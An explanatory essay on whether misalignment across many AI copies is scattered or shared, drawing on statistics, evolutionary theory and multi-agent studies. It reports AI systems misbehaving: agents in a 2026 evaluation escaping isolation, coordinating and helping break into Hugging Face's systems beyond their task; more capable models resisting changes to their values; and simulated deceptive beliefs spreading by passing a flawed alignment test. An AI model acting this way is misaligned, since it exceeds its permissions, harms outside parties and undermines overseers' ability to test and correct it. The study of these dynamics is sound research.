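# Random and Shared Misalignment in Populations of AI Systems

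## What random and shared misalignment mean

An AI system is misaligned when the values it acts on differ from the values its developers meant it to have. AI companies each run many copies of their language models at once, so it also matters whether all these systems go wrong in the same way, though discussions of misalignment usually concern one system at a time. Misalignment is random when the systems' values differ from the intended ones in unrelated directions, and shared when they differ in the same direction.

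A toy example shows the difference between random and shared misalignment. A population is a set of AI systems in use at the same time. Here it has four members, each a running copy, or agent. Each agent's values are a point in a plane, and the intended values, or target, are at (0,0). The horizontal axis is how much an agent flatters its users, and the vertical axis is how much risk it takes with their money. In the spread population, the agents are at (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), so one flatters users too much, one is needlessly harsh, one takes too much risk and one is too timid. In the bunched population, all four agents are at (1,0), so they all flatter users too much.

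All eight agents are a distance of 1 from the target, so an auditor who recorded only each agent's distance could not tell the two populations apart. But the spread population's average is (0,0), which is the target, while the bunched population's average is (1,0).

### The distance identity

Shift is the distance between a population's average and the target. Scatter is how far the members lie from their own average, measured as the mean of the squared distances. For n agents at points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with average $m$ and target $t$:

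$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i - t|^2 = |m - t|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i - m|^2$$

The average squared distance from the target equals the squared shift plus the scatter. This follows from writing $x_i - t$ as $(x_i - m) + (m - t)$, squaring, and averaging over all $i$. The cross term contains the sum of all the $x_i - m$, which is zero because $m$ is the average of the $x_i$. The proof works in any number of dimensions.

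The squared shift and the scatter add up to 1 in both populations. The spread population has a squared shift of 0 and a scatter of 1, and the bunched population has the reverse. Mixed cases fall in between. For example, if two agents are at (1,0) and two are at (0,1), the average is (½,½), and the squared shift and the scatter are ½ each.

Statisticians call this the bias-variance decomposition, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI errors in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times, then split the error into bias (the model keeps giving the same wrong answer) and variance (its answers change from run to run). They measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. The matching ratio here would be 1 for the spread population and 0 for the bunched one. The comparison is inexact because they compare one fixed model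 with itself, while a population may contain many models. But even a million copies of one erratic model can give different answers on the same occasion, so knowing that they share the same weights isn't enough to tell whether they will err together.

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two systems' departures from the target are related. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. When all departures have the same length, the cosine of the angle between two of them can serve as the measure. Every pair in the bunched population has a cosine of 1. In the spread population, four of the six pairs are at right angles and two point in opposite directions, so the average cosine is −1/3. The average is negative because the departures in this example cancel exactly. By contrast, if four agents each departed by 1 in an independent random direction, the expected squared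 shift would be 1/4, not 0.

The distinction between distance and direction also applies to real models. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when further training on narrow material, such as incorrect advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores it on eight separate behaviours, because two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour may misbehave in entirely different ways. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) measures value diversity and alignment separately in 18 multi-agent systems, each running on a single underlying model. The correlation between the two was −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to 0.37. Eighteen systems are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction, but neither quantity could be inferred from the other in these data.

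### Chance and selection

A lineage is a series of models, each made by modifying the previous one or training from it. Values can change along a lineage, or across a population, through drift or directional selection.

Drift is random change that favours no direction. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instruction data with three random seeds, then measured their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. Some biases hardly varied between seeds, but others were near zero under one seed and much higher under another. Training is not always this sensitive to the seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty pre-training runs of small language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes, and the runs were highly consistent apart from some outliers. But it measured performance and linguistic representations,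 and values may be less stable than either.

Directional selection is change in a population that occurs because people are more likely to keep, copy or deploy systems that have more of some trait. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates it with 512 users who each run an AI assistant. A user looks at a random peer and may copy that peer's model and instructions, and is more likely to do so when the peer's payoff advantage is larger. The population moves towards choices with higher payoffs and then fluctuates around them.

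Selection can also spread traits that nobody chose. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gives every belief in a simulated model two numbers, a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Only the test score affects which models get copied. When the two numbers were unrelated, deceptive beliefs (good score, bad effect) made up about 35% of the final population, up from an expected 25% at the start. When the numbers matched perfectly, the deceptive beliefs vanished. The beliefs are random numbers, so these percentages don't transfer to real models, but deceptive beliefs could spread this way whenever people trust a partly wrong test to select models.

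The vocabulary comes from biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* entry describes drift as indiscriminate sampling, in which heritable differences don't affect who reproduces, and selection as discriminate sampling, in which they do. It illustrates this with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large handful will roughly match the urn's mix of colours, but a small one may not. The AI usage is a little wider because it also covers luck within a single training run. Philosophers still disagree about the biological distinction. Jeler's *Two kinds of drift?* describes a camp that regards drift and selection as two aspects of one process.

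### Cause and distribution

"Random" can describe what caused a change or how the result is distributed, and the two are easy to confuse. Millstein (2006), in *Discussion of "Four Case Studies on Chance in Evolution"*, points out that the same zigzag in a gene's frequency can come from chance in a small population or from selection in an environment that keeps changing, so the pattern alone doesn't reveal the process. In AI systems, a random or nonrandom cause can produce misalignment that is either randomly distributed or shared.

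| | Departures independent (ρ near 0) | Departures shared (ρ near 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance** | Several training runs use the same data with different seeds, and each model picks up its own quirk. | One training run happens to end with a quirk, and the developer runs a million copies of that model. |
| **Selection** | Many trades each keep the assistants that suit them, and their tastes are unrelated. | Users everywhere drop assistants that give unwelcome answers and keep the flattering ones. |

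The million copies are the most important case because their misalignment has a random cause but is not randomly distributed. Nobody favoured the direction (1,0), and a second training run might have ended at (0,−1). But once the developer copies the model, the population has a squared shift of 1 and no scatter, just like the bunched population. Something similar happens in biology when a few migrants start a new population and their accidental traits become everyone's traits. Descent from a common ancestor raises ρ, whatever caused the ancestor's misalignment.

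Chance can produce agreement even without copying. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had GPT-4o agents talk in pairs and settle on a name for an object, "Dog" or "Cat". Each agent treats the label it receives as evidence, so an arbitrary early choice can spread through the population. With 8 agents, the winning label varied from run to run, but with 800, a weak bias in the agents consistently led to "Cat". A single run would show agreement in both cases, so an observer would have to repeat the experiment to learn the cause. Tanaka also tracks the population's average separately from its internal disagreement, which is scatter multiplied by the number of agents.

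Selection can favour variety. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of one agent that must choose each generation between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, only the copies that chose the task reproduce; in the other 20%, only those that followed the rule do. If every copy always chooses the task, each succeeds 80% of the time, but the whole group dies out the first time the rule is the successful choice. Its chance of lasting ten generations is about 11%. A group grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. The exact split depends on the assumption that copies making the unsuccessful choice leave no offspring.

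Family trees of models can help identify the cause. If fine-tuning changed models at random, two "siblings" made from the same parent should resemble each other less than either resembles the parent, because each would have changed independently. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Changes in that ecosystem therefore have a direction. The comparison used metadata such as licences, languages and tasks, so it isn't evidence about the models' values. Laufer and colleagues call these directed changes "drifts", although biologists use "drift" to mean random change.

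### What counts as a value, and who sets the target

All of this assumes that a language model has values that someone could plot. On the modest reading, values are stable dispositions to choose some things over others. This fits dispositionalism, the philosophical view that to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view to AI agents. On the narrow version of the view, these dispositions need not include any conscious experience.

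*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested for such dispositions by having 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. It found that the models had consistent preferences and that all 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like. This avoidance looks like a shared direction, but its cause is unknown because the experiments don't isolate what produced the choices.

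Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, are more sceptical. They reason that a model that chooses A over B should also choose an improved A over B. To test this, they built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of a statement from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose each version at least as often as the one below it. GPT-5.4 did so all the way up the ladder in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The test is strict, because one small dip fails a whole ladder. Still, the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, at 74.3% with reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that coherence rises with capability, but they counted circular choices among fixed options, so both results may be right.

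Prompts also affect the values a model expresses. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five personas, such as "utilitarian" and "corporate", and found that the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the benchmark's trust scores and the underlying model for 21%. The model's share would presumably be larger with milder personas. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines a model's values as a stable structure of preferences across contexts, but states that no single fixed vector describes them accurately. A point in the plane therefore summarizes a model's typical choices under some range of prompts, and copies of one model with different instructions may be at different points.

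The target of alignment is, if anything, more open to dispute. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that alignment presumes a stable and identifiable set of human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that researchers often leave "values" undefined and rarely ask whose values they mean. One response is to aim at the variety of values people actually hold. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects this, arguing that evolution fitted human values to short-term survival and tribal loyalty. Norms also change, so even an agreed target may not stay fixed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models this change, and in its simulations, values set centrally by developers bring distinct subcultures closer together.

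In the identity, only the shift depends on where the target is. If the users turn out to want flattery, the target moves to (1,0) and the bunched population is perfectly aligned. The spread population now has an average squared distance of 2, made up of a squared shift of 1 and a scatter of 1. Two people who disagree completely about the right values can therefore still agree on whether a set of AI systems is scattered.

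### The claims at issue

Three claims give the distinction its practical importance, and all of them are open to dispute.

- Scatter cancels. If agents err in unrelated directions, the gambler offsets the timid agent and the population as a whole does roughly what its developers intended. This needs the agents' effects to add up, so that the average is what counts. One gambler who can empty the account alone breaks it.
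- A common direction brings joint failure and coordination. Agents with the same flaw will fail on the same occasions, and agents that want the same thing may work together for it. These are separate effects: four flatterers can all mislead their users without any of them helping another.
- Any departure from a narrow target is dangerous, whatever its direction. On this view the acceptable values occupy a tiny region, and an agent at distance 1 is a threat wherever it sits. The spread population would then contain four different threats, and the fact that its average lies on the target would be no comfort.

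## How a population's values come to lean the same way

Two AI models can have the same flaw because they inherited it from a common ancestor, because people rewarded both of them for it, or because one copied the other. Knowing the cause helps predict whether the next model will have the flaw. A competitor's model built from scratch should not have a flaw that began by accident in the common ancestor, but it will probably have one that users reward.

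### Shared descent

Suppose each model in a lineage differs from the one before it by a small random change. For a single trait, such as how much a model flatters its users, each generation adds an independent amount with mean zero and variance σ². Two models share their first *s* generations, then the lineage splits and each branch goes through *a* more generations separately.

The trait in the two models is S + A and S + B, where S is the sum of the shared changes and A and B are the sums of the separate ones. The variances of independent changes add up, so each model has a variance of (s + a)σ². The covariance between the models is sσ², because S is the only part they have in common. Dividing one by the other gives the correlation:

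$$\rho = \frac{s\sigma^2}{(s+a)\sigma^2} = \frac{s}{s+a}$$

With 95 shared generations and 5 separate ones, the correlation ρ is 0.95, even without selection. If the lineage splits after 5 of the 100 generations, ρ is 0.05. Exact copies have no separate generations, so their ρ is 1.

If the lineage started on the target, each model is typically about 10σ away from it after 100 generations, but the two models are only about 3σ apart. In a large family of models that all split after generation 95, the expected squared shift is about 95σ² and the expected scatter is about 5σ², so nearly all of the family's misalignment is shared.

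The direction is unpredictable, because S is as likely to be negative as positive. A second lineage that shares no generations with the first has its own S, uncorrelated with the first lineage's. The two lineages will still lean the same way on a single trait half the time by chance, but the chance that they match on all of ten independent traits is 1 in 1,024.

Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, used a continuous version of the same random walk to argue that related species are not independent data points. If twenty species in one family are all large and twenty in another are all small, the size difference may reflect only one event, the split between the two families. He proposed comparing the differences that arose between sister species after they separated, since those differences are independent. Similarly, an auditor who finds the same quirk in forty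 fine-tuned versions of one base model has evidence of about one accident rather than forty.

The formula assumes that every generation changes a model equally, but pre-training presumably changes it far more than a light fine-tune does. It's therefore better to read s/(s + a) as the share of the total variance that built up before the split. If a developer trains one model on another's outputs, a technique known as distillation, the student may also pick up the teacher's accidents, even if the two have no common ancestor.

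### Shared pressure

Selection can give two unrelated lineages the same flaw. The geneticist George Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, derived a short formula for its effect. Let z be an agent's trait and w its reproductive success, which for an AI system is the number of copies that people carry into the next generation. If copies inherit the trait exactly, the next generation's average trait is the average of wz divided by the average of w. Subtracting the current average gives the change:

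$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

For example, suppose 50 of 100 assistants flatter their users (z = 1) and 50 don't (z = 0). Users' choices lead to an average of 1.1 copies of each flatterer and 0.9 of each other assistant. The covariance is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 and the average success is 1, so the share of flatterers should rise by 5 percentage points. It does, since the next generation has 55 flatterers and 45 others.

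The formula doesn't include ancestry, so two developers who have never exchanged code or data will get the same shift if their candidate models vary by the same amount and their users reward flattery equally strongly. Selection requires variation, so a developer whose candidates all flatter equally will see no change from selection. Price's full equation has a second term for changes between parent and offspring, which covers training that makes each model more flattering than its predecessor. Training on similar human ratings can therefore push two developers' models the same way even if neither ever chooses between candidates.

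Whether pressure or chance matters more depends on how long the pressure lasts. Random changes with standard deviation σ per generation partly cancel, so their typical total after t generations is σ√t. Steady pressure that shifts values by b per generation adds up to bt. Pressure therefore becomes the larger effect after (σ/b)² generations, which is 100 generations if σ is 0.1 and b is 0.01.

The same numbers determine how quickly unrelated lineages become correlated. If many lineages start at the target and all receive the same push, their squared shift is about b²t² and their scatter is about σ²t, so the correlation between two lineages' departures from the target is b²t²/(b²t² + σ²t).

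| Generations | Total push (bt) | Typical chance displacement (σ√t) | Correlation between unrelated lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.91 |

A weak push eventually outweighs chance, but this may happen too late to matter. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, put one cycle of training and deployment at roughly three months to a year, so 100 generations would take between 25 and 100 years. A stronger push would matter much sooner, and one with b equal to σ matches chance after a single generation. The values in the table are only illustrative, and the real ones probably differ from trait to trait. The push also has to keep its direction, because one that reverses every year adds up no faster than chance does.

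### Simulations of selection

In Eicher's simulation, only a test score determines which models people copy. In one version, beliefs fall into three clusters, with benign and deceptive beliefs having the same average score and neutral beliefs scoring lower. Selection therefore removes the neutral beliefs but can't distinguish benign beliefs from deceptive ones.

When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% of the final population. This comparison probably exaggerates the rise, because the 10% includes only beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% includes beliefs from any cluster that had a good score and a bad effect. If the other two clusters were equally common at the start, removing every neutral belief would raise the deceptive cluster's share only to about 18%.

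Eicher then let new beliefs enter at random in each generation. Under strong selection, this raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the models' true value remained slightly negative. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs made the true value worse. Making scores track true value more closely over time reduced deception but also lowered scores. Combining all three measures worked best, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points relative to the baseline without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

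*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies selection on language-model agents that each follow a short written "constitution". Each agent has one of 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna makes every decision. A barley farm and a hops farm must trade to produce beer, and each agent then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms die. Their replacements go to existing agents in proportion to investment and inherit those agents' constitutions, so giving beer to humans directly reduces an agent's reproductive success.

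In one treatment, all 100 farms began with the principle that they should give at least half of their beer to humans, but over 100 rounds they gave 13.9%. The standard error across ten runs was 0.65 percentage points, so the runs all declined by similar amounts, as we would expect of separate lineages under the same pressure. The decline was gradual. Many constitutions kept some language about humans until late in the simulation, but the commitments became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by notes on growth and seed yields.

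Editing probably contributed to this decline alongside selection. The agents revised their constitutions after every round, and each farm had a 25% chance per round of having one principle rewritten from scratch. A commitment to humans can be weakened in many more ways than it can be restored once lost, so editing would probably erode it even without selection. That erosion belongs to the second term of Price's equation. The main experiments ran selection and editing together, so they don't separate the two effects.

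### When selection favours alignment

Chassang's agents can read each other's constitutions before trading, which lets them punish selfishness. In a second treatment, they also refused to trade with anyone who wouldn't commit to giving humans at least 40%, and the share of beer reaching humans rose to 21.6%. A stricter rule, which also excluded partners who didn't screen their own partners, raised it to 26.7%. But the strict agents refused so many trades that they produced less beer overall, so humans received about the same amount under both rules (3,412 and 3,472 units).

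Strictness helps at first and then fails. If nearly everyone is a strict enforcer, a rare selfish newcomer finds almost nobody to trade with and dies out. But if selfish agents become the majority, strict enforcers have few partners and still give away part of their output. A population therefore shifts from enforcement to selfishness much more easily than it shifts back. Chassang derives the long-run share of enforcers in a finite population where mutations are rare but never stop. If enforcers give away half their output, their share is about 0.2% in a population of ten, and it shrinks as the population grows.

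A more flexible rule did better. "Pragmatic" agents applied all their trading restrictions only when average giving in the previous round was above 40%, and gave less when their partner hadn't committed to sharing. They delivered 4,334 units to humans, or 33.0% of their beer, although their generosity also declined over time. Even this partial success depends on the strong assumptions that agents can see the principles that really govern their partners and that production stays spread across many agents that need one another.

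Lo and Zhao describe another way for selection to favour alignment. Copies in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable all of them. They then need someone to restore them, and humans may prefer to restore copies that have been useful. In their model, helping humans uses up resources in normal times but acts as insurance against such failures. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run may therefore help humans some of the time.

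How often it helps depends on the chance of a failure in each generation, p, and the share of a copy's resources that helping uses up, c. If humans restore only helpful copies, the AI systems can't restore themselves, and there are no other rewards, the best share of helpful behaviour is p/c (or 1, if p/c is larger). With failures in 2% of generations and a cost of 10%, this is 20%. Two conditions must hold for the share to be above zero:

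- Humans must direct their help accurately. With the same numbers, and still no self-restoration, they must restore more than about 86% of helpful copies and fewer than about 14% of selfish ones.
- AI systems must remain dependent on humans. With perfectly accurate humans, helpful behaviour disappears once the systems' own capacity for restoration reaches about 20% of the human capacity.

Humans can do better by also rewarding helpful copies in normal times. If the extra reward makes up for what copies lose by helping, the lineage that always helps grows fastest.

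Both conditions could fail as AI develops. Systems may learn to restore themselves, and people may stop checking which ones deserve help, since checking takes effort and those who don't check still share the benefits. Even if some helpful behaviour survives, there may be too little to stop the human population from declining. The mixed strategy also requires copies to choose independently. If all the copies in a lineage make the same choice each time, a lineage that never varies its choice will generally grow fastest.

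Selection can thus favour good or bad values, depending on what people reward, and its results can be reversed. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that uses human rewards to learn when to put a rule of conduct ahead of its task. If its developers later train it in an environment that rewards only finishing the task, each exposure weakens what it learned. Provided the agent doesn't forget, the number of exposures needed to undo that learning is proportional to the length of its earlier experience.

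### Imitation

Agents can also come to agree while they are running, by copying each other's choices. In experiments on this, the agents are usually all based on one model. In the simplest design, every agent starts with one of two arbitrary options. One agent at a time sees what all the others have chosen and chooses again. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody rewards agreement or tells them to follow the majority.

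De Marzo (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that a single number, the "majority force", governs whether such groups can agree. Let m be option A's lead, meaning its share of the group minus option B's share. If β is the majority force, an agent chooses A with probability

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}[\tanh(\beta m) + 1]$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose A leads by 60% to 40%, so m is 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses A 69% of the time, so the lead tends to grow. With β = 0.5, it chooses A only 55% of the time and the lead tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1. Above it, a small accidental lead can grow into a consensus.

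The majority force weakens as groups get larger, so each model has a size beyond which its groups practically never agree. According to ScienceAlert, De Marzo and others found in a *Science Advances* study that this limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus at 1,000, the largest size tested. All of these are old models, and the more capable ones generally reached consensus in larger groups.

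*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. Each agent reads a list of everyone's choices, and a narrow majority is harder to detect in a longer list, while a 75% to 25% majority is obvious at any length. If this explanation is right, the limit need not apply to agents that meet in pairs, because they don't read a long list.

### Agreement against the agents' own preference

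Real choices are rarely arbitrary, and a model may prefer one of the options. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from gun ownership to cats and dogs. They added a bias h to the formula:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m + h)] + 1\}$$

A bias of h = 0.2 towards A has the same effect on an agent as a 20-point lead for A. If β is 2, an agent with this bias chooses A 69% of the time when the group is evenly divided. But if nearly everyone already supports B, conformity outweighs the bias, and the group settles with about 94% of its members on B and stays there for a long time. This can happen only when β is above 1 and the bias is below a limit, which is about 0.27 for β = 2.

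The experiments matched this prediction. Fifty agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the agents started evenly split, they always moved towards the first option. When 70% started on the second option, some runs ended on each option. When 90% started there, nearly all runs stayed there. With the same model, groups always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however many agents started on "fossil fuels". Gemma groups could get stuck on the option they were biased against in more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for groups running on a Gemini model and 30% for groups running on a GPT model.

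De Marzo and colleagues use "misalignment" narrowly, to mean a departure from the option that the same group reaches from an even start, whether or not that option is good. A group stuck on dogs when it would normally choose cats is misaligned in this sense. The experimenters also imposed the lopsided starts, but they showed that a temporary bloc of agents with fixed opinions can push a group to the other option, and that the group may stay there after the bloc leaves. A group can therefore end up with a large majority for the misaligned option without starting with one.

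### Chance in small groups, bias in large ones

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents meet in pairs instead of reading a list. In each meeting, both agents picked one of two words, and each gained 100 points if the words matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five meetings. To study groups too large to run directly, the researchers recorded each model's word probabilities for every possible memory and used those probabilities to simulate the meetings.

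In groups of 24, interaction sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and sometimes reversed one. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for instance, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This can happen because an agent's first choice isn't enough to predict how it will respond to a history of matches and mismatches.

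Larger groups produced more predictable results. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest of four group sizes to 100% in the largest. Above a certain group size, every run that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Tanaka, who found the same pattern with "Dog" and "Cat", offers an explanation. When an undecided agent happens to say one word rather than the other, the average of a group of N agents shifts by an amount proportional to 1/N. Over a round of N exchanges, these random shifts partly cancel, so their total is typically proportional to 1/√N. A built-in bias shifts the average by about the same amount per round whatever the group's size. In the earlier comparison, a larger group therefore has a smaller σ and the same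 b, so bias overtakes chance sooner.

A large population of one model can behave very predictably and still differ from a large population of another. Flint and colleagues found that Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Single agents from all four models had nearly identical preferences, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the difference.

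### How general the effect is

Agents don't always converge. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) placed agents in networks and had them choose between red and blue. Open models mostly failed to reach consensus unless every agent could communicate with the whole group, and talking only to neighbours made agreement harder for most of them. Llama 3 8B still showed a strong built-in bias towards red. When its agents talked to their neighbours, the largest connected group was red in every game.

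Newer models also respond to their peers, but in different ways. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), disagreement fell in every population when all the agents heard one another, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 best fit a pattern in which agents move towards their peers but stay partly anchored to their starting opinions. Gemini 3.7 Flash best fit a pattern in which all agents drift towards a common point. Anchoring preserves some of the scatter in a population's opinions, while a common drift adds to the shift in their average.

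Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, provides the clearest case of a common drift. He measured how eight small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, changed their confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's view. Each exchange tended to shift the group's average confidence in a direction that depended on the model and the wording of the message, whereas simple averaging of opinions would have left it unchanged. He used these measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. Who was connected to whom explained almost none of the outcome, and populations of four of the eight models became confident in false claims. The shift plays the same role as b, and even a tiny shift can add up over the thousands of exchanges possible within one deployment.

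### Agreement in answers and agreement in values

The choices in these experiments were simple, and conforming to an answer is different from acquiring a value. The models' weights didn't change, and as De Marzo and colleagues note, each agent still gives its usual answer when asked alone. Their prompt also encouraged conformity by showing each agent everyone's opinion except its own previous one, with no evidence or arguments. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results reveal "a basic ingredient" of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

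There is some evidence that peers can influence more serious choices. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to message each other, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face's systems. Chassang quotes two of the agents from reports on the incident. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned "peers doing it. We should continue", while the other called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined. Later agents also adopted an earlier agent's mistaken account of how the evaluation would score them. The agents thus passed on both a justification and a false belief, but many didn't join in, and the quotations don't show that any agent's underlying values had changed.

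Imitation could still change values over a longer period. If developers train the next generation of models on conversations in which agents have already converged on an answer, the new models may learn that answer as their own. Later models would then inherit what began as a temporary and perhaps accidental agreement, as they would any other shared change.

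## Whether current AI models scatter or lean the same way

Researchers have compared different models, repeated runs of a single model, and separately fine-tuned versions of one model. A result from one of these comparisons doesn't carry over to the others. For example, models from every developer could have the same average lean while copies of each model vary widely around it, or each model could lean consistently in its own direction.

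### Different models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, worked out what 23 language models prefer by making them choose. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then gave each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the model values it. Models don't always choose the same way, so each outcome's utility has an average and a variance. Let d be the amount by which the average utility of x exceeds that of y, and let s² be the sum of their two variances. The model then prefers x to y with probability

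$$\Phi(d/s)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of ½, then d and s are both 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best reproduced each model's choices, then tested them on choices they had held back. The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular (x over y, y over z, but z over x).

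Each model's utilities form a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists measures how similar they are. More capable models, as measured by the general knowledge test MMLU, had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pre-training data is the cause. If so, models would end up with related values even if their developers had never shared a model. The similarity figures alone can't confirm this explanation.

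Models can also have similar values without having similar misalignment. Suppose the target is (10,0), one model is at (10,1) and another is at (10,−1). The cosine between the two models' values is 0.98, but they depart from the target in opposite directions, so the cosine between their departures is −1. Any two models that learned the intended values almost perfectly would look alike on the first measure, even if their remaining errors were unrelated. To estimate ρ, a researcher would first have to subtract a target from each model's utilities. Mazeika and colleagues also simulated a citizens' assembly as a source of better values for AI, and a researcher could try using the assembly's utilities as the target.

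Developers probably want some of these trends. Larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion, for example. But they were also less willing to have their values changed, which looks worse. On 150 proposals for US policy, the models clustered closely together compared with simulated American politicians. Politicians are unusually divided, though, so almost any other group of people or machines might look clustered beside them. The clustering also doesn't show whether a shared lean is misalignment, because that depends on what the developers intended. A developer that wanted its model to take moderate positions might be content with such a cluster.

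*Do LLMs Have Values?* compares the answers of 106 models with those of about 95,000 people on 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each model answered every question against 625 backgrounds, one for each combination of five levels of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. The researchers converted all the answers into scores on ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including power, security and benevolence.

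Most models were further from every country than any two countries were from each other. The largest distance between two national groups was 0.484, and most models exceeded this even for the country they resembled most. The researchers treated both a model's answers and a country's answers as bell-shaped distributions, so that they could split the squared distance into a difference of averages and a difference of spread. For a single value, the split is

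$$W^2 = (\mu_m - \mu_h)^2 + (\sigma_m - \sigma_h)^2$$

where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation, and *m* and *h* stand for the model and the human group. About 91.9% of the squared distance came from the difference of averages. If the averages differed by 0.6 and the standard deviations by 0.18, for example, the share would be about 92%.

Each comparison behind the 91.9% figure involves one model and one national group. The model's spread is how much its own answers vary across backgrounds, and the human spread is how much people within a country vary. Neither measures how much models differ from each other, so this split is not the one between squared shift and scatter, and it doesn't show that 91.9% of the models' misalignment is shared. If half of the models scored 0.6 above a country on power and the other half scored 0.6 below it, each could still have a share of 92%. The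 second term is also zero whenever the two spreads are equal, even if both are large.

The positions of individual models are better evidence of a common direction. *Do LLMs Have Values?* sorts the human respondents into five types and reports which type each of 22 models most resembles. Nine of the 12 closed models were closest to the "Dynamic Challenger", the rarest type at 10.5% of respondents, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Six of the nine come from OpenAI and probably share data, methods or ancestors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six unrelated models would be. The other three are a DeepSeek model, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same developer and generation as Sonnet 4.6, was closest to a different type.

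The ten open models agreed less with the closed ones. Six were closest to the "Quiet Conformist", which scores low on everything, three to the "Conventional Authority", and only one to the Dynamic Challenger. The open models were mostly small, so this result fits the finding that capable models are more alike. It also fits the simpler explanation that a few companies make most of the capable models.

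Further training with the same general technique can push model families in different directions and leave them with different leans. Fine-tuning to follow instructions moved Qwen models almost straight towards the human average, but moved early Llama models in a direction well away from it.

A model's distance from the human average measures misalignment only if you want the model to mirror the public. A company may not want its model to care about power or tradition as much as a typical person does, and the study attributes the narrow range of values to developers training models to be stable, controllable tools.

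### Repeated runs of one model

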